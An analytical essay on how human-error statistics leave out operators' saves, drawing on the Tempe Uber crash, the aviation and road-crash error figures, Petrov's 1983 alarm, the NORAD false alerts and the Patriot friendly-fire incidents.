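So operators are worth having if their catch rate is higher than their share of the accidents. If that share is 80%, they must catch more than 80% of dangerous faults. A regulator can therefore use the share to work out what catch rate operators need, but not what their catch rate is.

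Holbrook's table lists 388 accidents, 310 of them involving human error. Pilots would have needed 310 saves in ten years to match that number. Even if only 0.001% of the 48.8 million flights with a malfunction were saves, there would have been 488 of them. If crews had missed a machine fault in all of the other 78 accidents (some must have had other causes), they would have caught 86% of the faults that would otherwise have led to an accident.

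These results rest on strong assumptions. The formula treats all accidents as equally bad, gives each a single cause, and assumes that engineers would not redesign the machine to run without an operator.

The most important assumption is that nothing replaces the operator. If software on the fault-prone machine caught 95% of the faults and started no accidents of its own, there would be 50 accidents, half as many as with the operators, even though the operators made 980 saves. A large number of saves shows that something has to catch the faults. Whether that should be a person depends on how well the alternative would do the job, so a comparison of accident rates, where one exists, is better evidence than the number of saves or the share of accidents blamed on humans.

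### Missed catches counted as human error

The formula also assumes that investigators put each accident in the right group. They often don't, because an operator who fails to correct a machine's fault has also made an error, and that error is usually the last event before the accident.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 dangerous faults, operators catch 92% of them, and operators start only 20 accidents. The record again holds 100 accidents, and the correct human-error share is 20%. If investigators blame operators for three-quarters of the 80 missed faults, the published share is 80%. These operators made 920 saves and started 20 accidents, but their record looks the same as the other two.

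A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can happen. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched its classification of her several times, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. With each change it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

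The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, in case the alarm was false, and to leave the response to the operator. It did not alert her when that second began. After that second, the car could no longer stop in time, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard if doing so would only soften the impact. The company had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking during tests because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. When a British research centre later recreated the crash with a standard Volvo of the same model, the car either stopped short of the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

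The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and concluded that the operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been paying attention.

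The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the operator, distracted by her phone, was not watching the road or supervising the software. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The report's findings include the software's failure to recognise the pedestrian, but the statement of probable cause does not mention it.

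Anyone compiling a table from that statement would enter the crash as human error. In the formula it belongs with the missed faults, m(1 − c), because the software failed first and the operator then failed to correct it. If the driver's seat had been empty, the same car would have hit the woman at about the same speed, so the crash is not evidence that removing the operator would have made the car safer.

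The NTSB's choice is still defensible. Watching the road was the operator's main job, company rules forbade her to use her phone, and she spent about a third of the trip looking down at it. Investigators look for what could have prevented a crash, and an attentive operator probably would have prevented this one. Someone deciding whether cars need operators, however, has to know what started the crash.

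Earlier operators may also have hidden the software's weakness. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing the road between junctions. If an operator braked before the software had to respond, that may have been a save, but supervisors rarely watched the video from the cameras inside the cars.

The crash also suggests that the catch rate may not be fixed. Research that the NTSB cites found that people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when it seldom fails. Bruce Landsberg, then the board's vice chairman, pointed out that the operator had made the same trip 73 times without a crash. If c falls as m falls, saves decline faster than faults, and a system that once resembled the fault-prone machine may come to resemble the reliable one, where the operators do more harm than good.

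### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the operator's position in such cases a "moral crumple zone". She argues that an operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, protecting the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Arizona prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

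The comparison fits Tempe only in part. The operator could have taken control at any moment by braking or steering, so she had more control than the phrase suggests. The NTSB also did not protect Uber, since much of its report concerns the company's "inadequate safety culture", including its decision about five months earlier to put one operator in each car instead of two. But a table of causes usually has room for only one or two words per accident, so it would leave out most of this criticism.

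A company that investigates its own crash has a stronger reason to blame the operator and look no further. Homendy (2022), who chairs the NTSB, said in a speech that Uber might have attributed the collision to human error and not investigated it. That is speculation, but the changes Uber made afterwards suggest what might have gone unfixed. It changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, allow for people crossing outside crosswalks, and stop delaying braking in emergencies, none of which a new rule about phones would have done. Uber also kept Volvo's automatic braking on and put a second operator back in the car.

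Investigators sometimes treat an operator's error as something the company should have guarded against, and name the company's failure as the probable cause. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) recalled the 2014 break-up of SpaceShipTwo, a spacecraft on a test flight. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the builder's failure to protect against the possibility that "a single human error" could lead to catastrophe. In Tempe, the probable cause was the operator's lapse, and the missing protection was a contributing factor. Both findings are reasonable, but a tally based on probable causes would count Tempe against the operator and SpaceShipTwo against the company.

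### The aviation figure of 70% to 80%

Holbrook took his range for the human-error share from Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell, who devised a widely used scheme for classifying the errors behind aviation accidents. In their own reports, they state the figure more carefully than many people who quote it. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, write only that human error "has been implicated" in 70% to 80% of accidents, including military ones. This estimate was already current among researchers and did not come from applying their scheme. They cited it to explain why accident databases needed a better way of recording errors.

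The 80% estimate covers accidents that analysts attributed at least partly to human error. If an engine fails in bad weather and the crew responds too late, the accident counts in full towards the 80%, and it could also count towards a figure for engine failures or weather. The other 20% are accidents with no recorded human error, so they do not show how many accidents began with a machine failure. Most accidents in which an operator failed to catch a problem are in the 80%.

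The wording has since changed. According to a news release from the University of Illinois, where Wiegmann worked, the two researchers say that human error "leads to" 70% to 80% of accidents. That phrase suggests that the error started the accident, which the original wording does not imply.

Wiegmann and Shappell (2001) later applied the scheme themselves to American accidents from 1990 to 1996, in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*. Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues (2006) followed with a larger study, *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*. Their journal article on the same work describes how six pilots used NTSB and FAA records to classify the causes of 1,020 commercial accidents from a 13-year period. Most of the causes concerned the crew or the environment, and far fewer concerned supervisors or organisations.

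That could mean organisations seldom contribute to accidents. But the six pilots could classify only what was in the files, so it could also mean that investigators of smaller accidents wrote little about the role of organisations. The study can't separate the two explanations.

Researchers still produce such tallies. *An Analysis of Commercial Aircraft Accidents* (2025) applies the same scheme to 57 accidents involving scheduled American airliners between 2020 and 2024. With so few accidents, chance alone could move a share of 80% by about ten percentage points in either direction.

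### The 94% of road crashes

The claim that human error causes 94% of car crashes comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page summary by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Between 2005 and 2007, its investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. NHTSA weighted this sample to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. The investigators normally gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash happen, which was often the last failure in the chain leading up to it.

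| Critical reason assigned to | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Driver | 94% |
| Vehicle | 2% |
| Road or weather | 2% |
| Unknown | 2% |

NHTSA warned that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a finding of fault. It also explained that its investigators had not inspected the vehicles in detail. They mostly looked from outside, so they could find a worn tyre but were unlikely to find a hidden defect. A crash caused by a fault in a car's electronics would probably have been counted among the 94%.

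The method almost guarantees a high percentage for drivers. Someone driving by hand does nearly everything, so the last failure before a crash is nearly always something the driver did or failed to do. If investigators used the same method on driverless cars, they would assign most critical reasons to the software or to other road users, and the percentage would not show whether the cars crashed more or less often than people.

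The formula for the human-error share does not fit this figure well either. Most of the drivers in the survey were not supervising an automated system, so they had no machine decisions to correct. Without a driver, a hand-driven car would not move, so it would not have m accidents. The survey instead misses saves such as the times a driver braked for a child or steered around someone else's mistake. A software driver would have to make those saves as well as avoid the 94%.

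The number was repeated without NHTSA's caveat, including on the agency's own website, which stated that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error" in a passage promoting automated vehicles. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) reports that Jack Danielson, a senior NHTSA official, told Congress in 2017 that over 90% of serious crashes were due to human choice and error. Landsberg used a similar figure in his statement attached to the Tempe report, though he also wrote that automation had played a significant part in the crash.

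The general claim predates the 2015 summary, and Smith (2013), in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, traces it back to a 1979 American study. Smith, a law professor, thought "some ninety percent" was a useful starting point for discussing automated driving but should not settle the discussion, partly because automation moves some errors from the driver to the designer.

Homendy has campaigned against the 94% figure. In TTNews' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, she calls it "dangerous" because it relieves everyone except drivers, including the government department that published it, of responsibility for safety. The article also reports that NHTSA promised to change the wording on its website. According to Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), critics faulted the study for ignoring road designs that encourage speeding.

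In her 2026 remarks she went beyond criticizing one number and said that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence" of failures elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with the statement of probable cause in the Tempe report, which she signed as a board member. The NTSB also linked the large majority of 2018 road deaths directly to human error in testimony to the Senate. Errors can be both causes and consequences, so her claim is too strong. Her practical point, that an investigation should continue after it has found the error, does not depend on that claim.

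Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, objects mainly to the inference about machines. Koopman (2023) told a House committee that industry advocates were wrong to claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. He said computers don't drive drunk but cope badly with situations they have not been trained on, and he listed robotaxis that had run over fire hoses and dragged downed power lines along the street. He expected software to make mistakes too, and wanted to know how many there would be and how serious.

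IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* used a national survey in which driver error was the final failure in more than nine in ten crashes. It estimated that automated cars could avoid only about a third of the crashes simply by seeing better and never being incapacitated. To prevent the rest, designers would have to make the cars prioritize safety over speed and convenience.

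Waymo's cars have since had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, so a third was far below the limit for a well-designed system. But nobody could have predicted this from the 94% figure, which would have been the same if Waymo's software had been dreadful.

### Using the tallies to decide what to fix

Tallies of human error can help prevent accidents, and the people who compile them usually have that in mind. Shappell and Wiegmann complained that the existing databases made it hard to find ways of preventing accidents. According to the University of Illinois, they thought investigators had become good at finding mechanical failures but not at identifying human errors. If an airline knows only that a crew made a mistake, it can't tell whether to change the training, the checklist or the display. A classification that separates poor decisions from slips in handling the controls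 helps it decide where to start.

NHTSA's breakdown is useful in the same way. Of the crashes assigned to drivers, 41% involved errors of recognition, such as distraction or not looking properly, 33% involved poor decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions, and 7% were mostly cases of falling asleep. Engineers developing automatic braking can reasonably conclude that many drivers fail to see the danger in time. Steve Gent, the director of traffic and safety at Iowa's transport department, defended the 94% on similar grounds, telling Streetsblog that his agency used it for education and not to judge individual crashes. That is fair, but he also called it the best estimate of the "cause" of crashes, and NHTSA had asked people not to describe it that way.

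Missing saves do little to distort estimates of how many accidents better operator training would prevent. In the earlier examples, operators start 80 accidents on each machine, although they make 980 saves on one and 30 on the other. Training that halves those accidents would prevent 40 on each machine.

The best remedy for a human error may not involve the person who made it. In 2022 an Amtrak train derailed after hitting a dump truck at a crossing in Mendon, Missouri. Homendy says the NTSB did not blame the driver, because the crossing's design made it hard to see approaching trains and hard for heavy trucks to stop. The state then dealt with that crossing and 49 others. A tally that listed the crash as driver error could still have led the state to do this if someone had noticed the same error at many similar crossings.

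Missing saves also matter when a measure against human error weakens operators' ability to catch faults. Suppose designers lock operators out of some controls, which halves the accidents operators start, from 80 to 40, but lowers their catch rate by five percentage points. On the reliable machine, missed faults rise from 20 to 22.5, and total accidents fall from 100 to 62.5. On the fault-prone machine, missed faults rise from 20 to 70 and total accidents from 100 to 110. Investigators would then attribute 36% of the fault-prone machine's accidents to human error, down from 80%, so the change would look like a success to anyone who judged it by that percentage.

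## Saves in nuclear warning and air defence

The armed forces that run missile-warning centres decide what the public learns about them. Unlike airlines, they don't let observers watch their crews at work, and unlike Waymo, they don't publish their incidents. Even so, the most famous save comes from one of these centres. Historians mostly agree on what the officer there did, but not on what would have happened if he had acted differently.

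### Petrov's night

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The satellites watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. The Soviet military had accepted the system for service only nine months earlier. Relations with the United States were unusually bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders worried that a NATO exercise planned for the autumn would be cover for an attack.

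Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". Thirty years later, in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov described what followed. He sat for a few seconds, unable to move. The computer rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. A minute later it reported a second launch, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and changed its message to "missile strike". His instructions were to rely on the computer and inform his superiors immediately.

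Petrov doubted the warning for several reasons. He expected an American attack to be massive, but the system reported only five missiles. The system was new and had given false alarms before. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, and his crew could not confirm a launch by eye from the satellite pictures. The clarity of the warning also bothered him, because he was not sure a target could pass all 28 or 29 required checks in the circumstances. He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded, and in hindsight he put his odds of having been right at 50-50.

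His reasoning was probably better than those odds suggest. The odds that such a warning is real are

odds = (chance of an attack that night × chance that an attack would look like this) / chance of such a false alarm

Suppose the chance of an American attack on any one night that autumn was 1 in 10,000, which is more than 3% a year. Suppose also that one attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, and that the new satellites would produce a false alarm like this on one night in 1,000. The odds that the alarm was real are then 0.0001 × 0.01 / 0.001, or 1 to 1,000. These numbers are guesses, but an attack would have to be a thousand times more likely to make the odds even. The computer assessed only the satellite signal, while Petrov also considered how a war was likely to start.

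*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) offers a likely explanation of the alarm. Near the equinox, the sun, the satellite and an American missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds may have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. An official Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, to view the missile fields from a second angle.

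A few days after the alarm, Petrov received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. In other interviews he said that his commander had first praised him and promised a reward. He thought the reward never came because giving it would have forced his superiors to punish those responsible for the faulty system. According to Forden and colleagues, he also believed that investigators had tried to blame the alarm on human error to avoid admitting that the military had rushed the equipment into service. Only Petrov's word supports this, but if he was right, investigators almost recorded a save as an operator's mistake.

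Petrov kept silent for ten years because he thought the failure was shameful for the Soviet army. The story came out through the memoirs of Yuri Votintsev, the general who had commanded the Soviet missile-warning and missile-defence forces. Some accounts date these memoirs to 1998, but *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) cites them from a 1993 Russian military history journal, with issue numbers. The 1993 date is more convincing, and it fits the ten years of silence. Western reporters interviewed Petrov in the late 1990s, which may explain the 1998 date.

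### Who else would have had to believe the alarm

According to Podvig, a researcher who specialises in Russian nuclear forces, Petrov could not have stopped the alarm, because the computer had apparently already sent it up the whole chain of command, as far as the central command post of the General Staff. His report added a judgement that the alarm was false. In the popular version, which the BBC's article repeats, he kept the warning from his superiors, who would almost certainly have retaliated, although the article also describes his call to headquarters.

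Above his bunker in the chain of command were the command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. If the General Staff had believed the warning, its duty officer would have set up a conference call with the country's leaders. They could then have issued a "preliminary command", which switched on the channels for a launch order but did not launch anything itself. In peacetime the equipment was physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leaders would then normally have waited until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.

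This caution followed from Soviet strategy. In the late 1960s Soviet planners considered launching on warning but chose instead to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. Their radars could not detect missiles early enough for a safe decision, and they were confident that enough of their own missiles would survive. By 1983 they were moving towards firing while an attack was in progress, but the procedure still relied on detecting explosions.

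Earlier alarms support Podvig's account. False warnings of missile attacks went up the system in January 1978 and March 1979, the first as far as the General Staff, but neither led anyone to start the launch procedure. Podvig concludes that the higher command posts would probably have recognised the 1983 alarm as false even without Petrov, and that people have somewhat exaggerated the danger.

Others who know the subject disagree. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, said that the Soviet system in 1983 was on "hair-trigger alert" and expected an attack. He thought that leaders who received a report of an attack and had a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, feared that they might have decided to strike first. Podvig's evidence is also thin. He acknowledges that Soviet documents on such incidents are virtually nonexistent and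 that most of the information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Because the files are closed, the lack of any sign that a general believed the alarm is weak evidence that none did.

The dispute is about how likely it is that Petrov's report was necessary to avert a war. Suppose there was a one in ten chance that the General Staff would have accepted a confirmed alarm, a one in ten chance that the leaders would then have issued the preliminary command, and a one in 20 chance that they would then have launched before any explosion. The probability that Petrov's report averted a war would then be one in 2,000. The real figure could be higher, because all these people shared the same fears and the same faulty satellite data. Even at one in 2,000, if a nuclear war would have killed 100 million people, his report saved 50,000 lives on average. He probably did not prevent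 a war, but he very likely made one less probable.

The same disagreement runs through the wider literature on close calls. Chatham House, a London research institute, argued in 2014 that individuals had prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, reviewed the known cases since 1945 and argued that none had come close to nuclear war. Chatham House applies the first view of missing saves to nuclear weapons, while Tertrais is closer to the sceptics. The second view, that accident rates already include the saves, doesn't help here because there is no accident rate to consult.

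### Arkhipov and the Okinawa order

The evidence is weaker for Vasily Arkhipov's case than for Petrov's. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had heard nothing from Moscow for several days, the batteries were nearly flat and the air conditioning had failed. In the best-known version, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo. The political officer agreed, but the launch also needed the consent of Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard. Arkhipov refused and persuaded Savitsky to surface.

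The witnesses' accounts differ. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, credited Arkhipov with preventing the torpedo's use, but in 2002 he gave a less dramatic account in which Savitsky lost his temper and then calmed down. In 1997 Arkhipov himself described a moment after the submarine had surfaced, when an American aircraft blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired past the boat. The historian Sergey Radchenko pointed out in 2024 that the story depends on oral testimony, and that the documents the Russian defence ministry declassified in 2022 do not mention it. That omission proves little, because a captain had every reason not to report that he had almost fired a nuclear weapon without orders.

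Even if the best-known version is accurate, the case provides little evidence about people and machines, because no automated system had failed and one officer corrected another. In the line audits, it would have counted as a crew catching its own error.

The claim about Okinawa has even less support. In 2015 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the account of John Bordne, a former American airman who had served with nuclear cruise missiles on the island. He said that crews there received a coded order to launch during the night of 28 October 1962. In his account, the senior officer on site, Captain William Bassett, hesitated because the alert level was too low for a real launch order and most of his missiles' targets were not in the Soviet Union. Bassett questioned the order, and his superiors withdrew it. Bassett had died in 2011. A Japanese journalist reported that a second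 veteran, who would not give his name, had confirmed the story. Other men who had served with the missiles told *Stars and Stripes*, the American military newspaper, that it had not happened.

If Bordne is right, his was a more direct save than Petrov's, because the order had already reached the people who could launch. The Petrov incident is well established, with evidence from a satellite, a commander's memoirs and an investigation, and only its consequences are in doubt. In Bordne's case, people dispute whether there was an order at all. Military logs might settle this, but without them the claim should carry almost no weight in an estimate of how often operators prevent disasters. The lack of confirmation should not count as evidence against operators, though, because an army that had sent such an order by mistake would be very unlikely to publicise it.

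### What American commanders counted

For a short period, the public record contains a count as well as stories. After two false alarms in June 1980, the US Senate's armed services committee asked two of its members to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), gives figures for the previous 18 months.

Satellites and radars sent their data to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which analysed all of it; the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and an alternate centre in Maryland. If the data suggested a missile, the duty officers held a telephone conference, with two higher levels of conference for more serious warnings.

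| Conference | Who joined | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the President | 0 |

Some later accounts give five threat assessments. Phillips's *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, a 1981 article in the Harvard student newspaper, counts five false alerts in two years, and a report by Congress's auditors lists a threat assessment on 6 June 1980. That entry seems to be a mistake, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*, a White House memo written the same day, records that officers had kept the alarm below that level.

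The officers held about seven conferences a day and stopped all but four of the alarms before they reached senior commanders. Counting these as thousands of saves would repeat the defect in Holbrook's count of 48.8 million flights. All of the 3,703 routine conferences followed either a real signal, such as a heat source that resembled a rocket, or a change in the position or settings of the sensors. Engineers had made the system sensitive so that it would not miss a launch, and relied on people to sort the signals. This was routine work, and a duty officer's mistake would have had to pass through several levels of command to cause a launch.

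The number of conferences also depends on more than the danger. Routine conferences rose from 129 a month in 1979 to 360 a month in the first half of 1980, and conferences on possible threats rose from 6.5 to 11.5 a month. Changes in the sensors or in what Soviet forces were launching are more likely to explain these increases than a change in the officers' skill.

The count leaves out false attack warnings generated by a computer or communications link alone, which are the events most like the machine faults in the formula for the human-error share. NORAD's spokesmen thought these happened two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980. On 28 May 1980, for example, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and one at the alternate centre in Maryland showed 9,000. The officers dismissed the numbers without holding a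 conference, so the event is not in the table. The public did not know of it until 2012, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a collection of declassified papers published that year by the National Security Archive in Washington.

### The false missiles of June 1980

Six days later the same fault caused a serious alarm. To check that its lines were working, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A computer chip that cost less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

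Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the timeline from declassified papers that sometimes conflict. At about 02:25 on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, but the duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, the crews shut the engines down, and then 2,020 land-based missiles appeared. At 02:37 the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. Officers there called a conference and ten minutes later raised it to a threat assessment, although by then staff at every command post were convinced that the data were false. The threat assessment triggered prepared actions, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alarm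 ended after 33 minutes.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the human part correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction". The officers had noticed that no sensor had detected a missile, that the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and that they differed between command posts. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, likewise assured President Carter that "human safeguards" would stop a false alarm from causing anything irreversible.

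Podvig concludes nearly the opposite, that having a human in the loop guarantees very little. The officers at the Strategic Air Command could see the raw data from the satellites and some of the radars, which showed no attack, but they still acted on a display of random numbers because their checklist required it. He finds no good reason for the threat assessment. On 6 June, when NORAD was running the same computers to try to reproduce the error, the false missiles reappeared and the Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again. The command ended its alert 13 minutes after the conference had closed.

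Both judgements fit the facts because they concern different decisions. The officers correctly rejected the idea of an attack, and nobody came close to launching a weapon. But they also turned a display fault into a half-hour alert with aircraft in the air. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment, which is an alarm procedure, to make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

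The repairs show that a machine could do part of the officers' work. NORAD removed missile numbers from the test message and gave its staff their first display of the data it was sending out. The Strategic Air Command's duty officers had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. Under most conditions, they now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensor data first. Software can check two of the three clues the officers used to recognise the false warning, that the sensors showed no attack and that the displays disagreed. Judging whether an attack makes sense, as Petrov did, is harder to automate.

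Rejecting false alarms is also weak grounds for praising officers, because no real attack has ever come, and an officer who rejected every warning without looking at it would have a perfect record. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. Podvig's 2025 paper notes that Soviet operators thought their warning systems unreliable and tended to interpret ambiguous signals as malfunctions. That habit has led to the right conclusion every time so far, but nobody knows how it would perform in a real attack.

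### Alarms that people caused

People also caused some of the false alarms that other people caught. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show a senior party official how the system worked. He did not tell his superiors, and the computer sent a simulated Chinese attack to every higher command post. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. The alarm of March 1979 occurred when the system treated the path of an American missile, which was meant for calibration, as real.

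Similar incidents happened in the United States. During one test, an operator's error led to a wrong switch setting at a satellite ground station in Australia, which then transmitted test data as real. The test team recognised the mistake.

The American false alarm of 9 November 1979 is also usually blamed on a person. Screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. Fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post, without him aboard. Colonel William Odom, a military aide, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, by phone. In Robert Gates's later account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

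Pentagon officials told the press that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and its output passed into the live warning display in a way nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the failure. A tally of causes would probably list the event as human error, because the press reports did. The more likely cause seems to be the decision to run a simulated attack on a computer connected to the live displays, which was a matter of design and management.

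Of the four threat assessments, one came from simulated data and one from a faulty chip. A third came on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the Oregon coast mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine's missile. Odom took the call at four in the morning and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that were left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The fourth involved no false data but was caused by a Soviet training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that missiles had taken off from the Kuril Islands and that the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

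In January 1995 a communication failure led to an alarm in Russia after Norwegian scientists launched a large research rocket. Norway had announced the launch, but the operators of a Russian radar apparently never received the notice. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase" during the alarm, but Podvig thinks it more likely that officials demonstrated the device to him afterwards. If so, Yeltsin's account overstated the danger, as witnesses' accounts also can.

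The closest thing to a measured catch rate comes from the Soviet rocket forces. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. One division obeyed and the others recognised the order as a mistake, which gives a catch rate of about 97%. But the figure comes from a single book by a former Soviet officer, the centres could probably talk to one another, and the order was to raise readiness, not to launch. It is still better evidence than any single officer's story, because it includes the division that failed to catch the mistake.

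### After 1980

Yearly totals that researchers reprinted in the 1980s match Senators Hart and Goldwater's figures for 1979 and continue to 1984. For 1977 to 1984 they add up to 20,784 routine conferences and 1,152 on possible threats. The latter peaked at 255 in 1983. Later writers report that NORAD then stopped releasing the numbers. The conferences continued. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) describes them as the normal response when NORAD's sensors detected a launch. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that the warning system had continued to fail after 1980 without setting off alerts.

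Researchers disagree about how many close calls remain secret. The political scientist Andrew Bennett considers the known cases a biased and incomplete set because governments keep the rest classified, and he presumes the true number is higher. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known. Both could be right if secrecy mostly hides minor events. But the American event of 28 May 1980 took 32 years to become public, even though the United States has a freedom of information law, and Votintsev's memoirs appeared only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. An incident in a country without such a law or a similar collapse could stay secret indefinitely.

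### Patriot batteries in 2003

Air defence crews face the same choice much more often, and some of their mistakes are public. The American Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and it can select targets and fire at them automatically while its crew watches.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a radar-homing missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both men on the aircraft. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

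British investigators found many causes for the loss of the Tornado, including the criteria Patriot's software used to recognise missiles, the Patriot crew's training, the battery's lack of contact with its headquarters, and a probable failure of the aircraft's identification signal. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. As at Tempe, someone tallying errors could count these deaths against the operators who fired or the software that had misidentified the aircraft.

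The panel also reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and that, with some 60 Patriot units in the field, friendly aircraft could have appeared to the batteries millions of times. The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. Patriot also engaged nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the 11 targets its crews engaged, or 18%, were friendly. The second rate is more alarming than the first, but neither gives the crews' catch rate.

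Calculating the share of errors that crews caught requires knowing how often the software wrongly classified a friendly aircraft as a target. If it did so three times and crews fired on two of the aircraft, they caught a third of the errors. If it did so 200 times and crews still fired on only two, they caught 99%. Investigators studied the batteries that fired, but not those whose crews doubted a track and waited.

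One decision to hold fire is well known because another crew fired at the same aircraft. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate *Sides* nearby, had been tracking the same aircraft and had correctly decided that it was no threat.

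### Petrov in the argument over human control

Campaigners and officials who want people to keep control of weapons often cite these cases. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on some autonomous weapons, gave posthumous awards to Arkhipov in 2017 and Petrov in 2018. As US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken said that artificial intelligence should not be "in the loop" or decide how and when to use a nuclear weapon. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of that decision.

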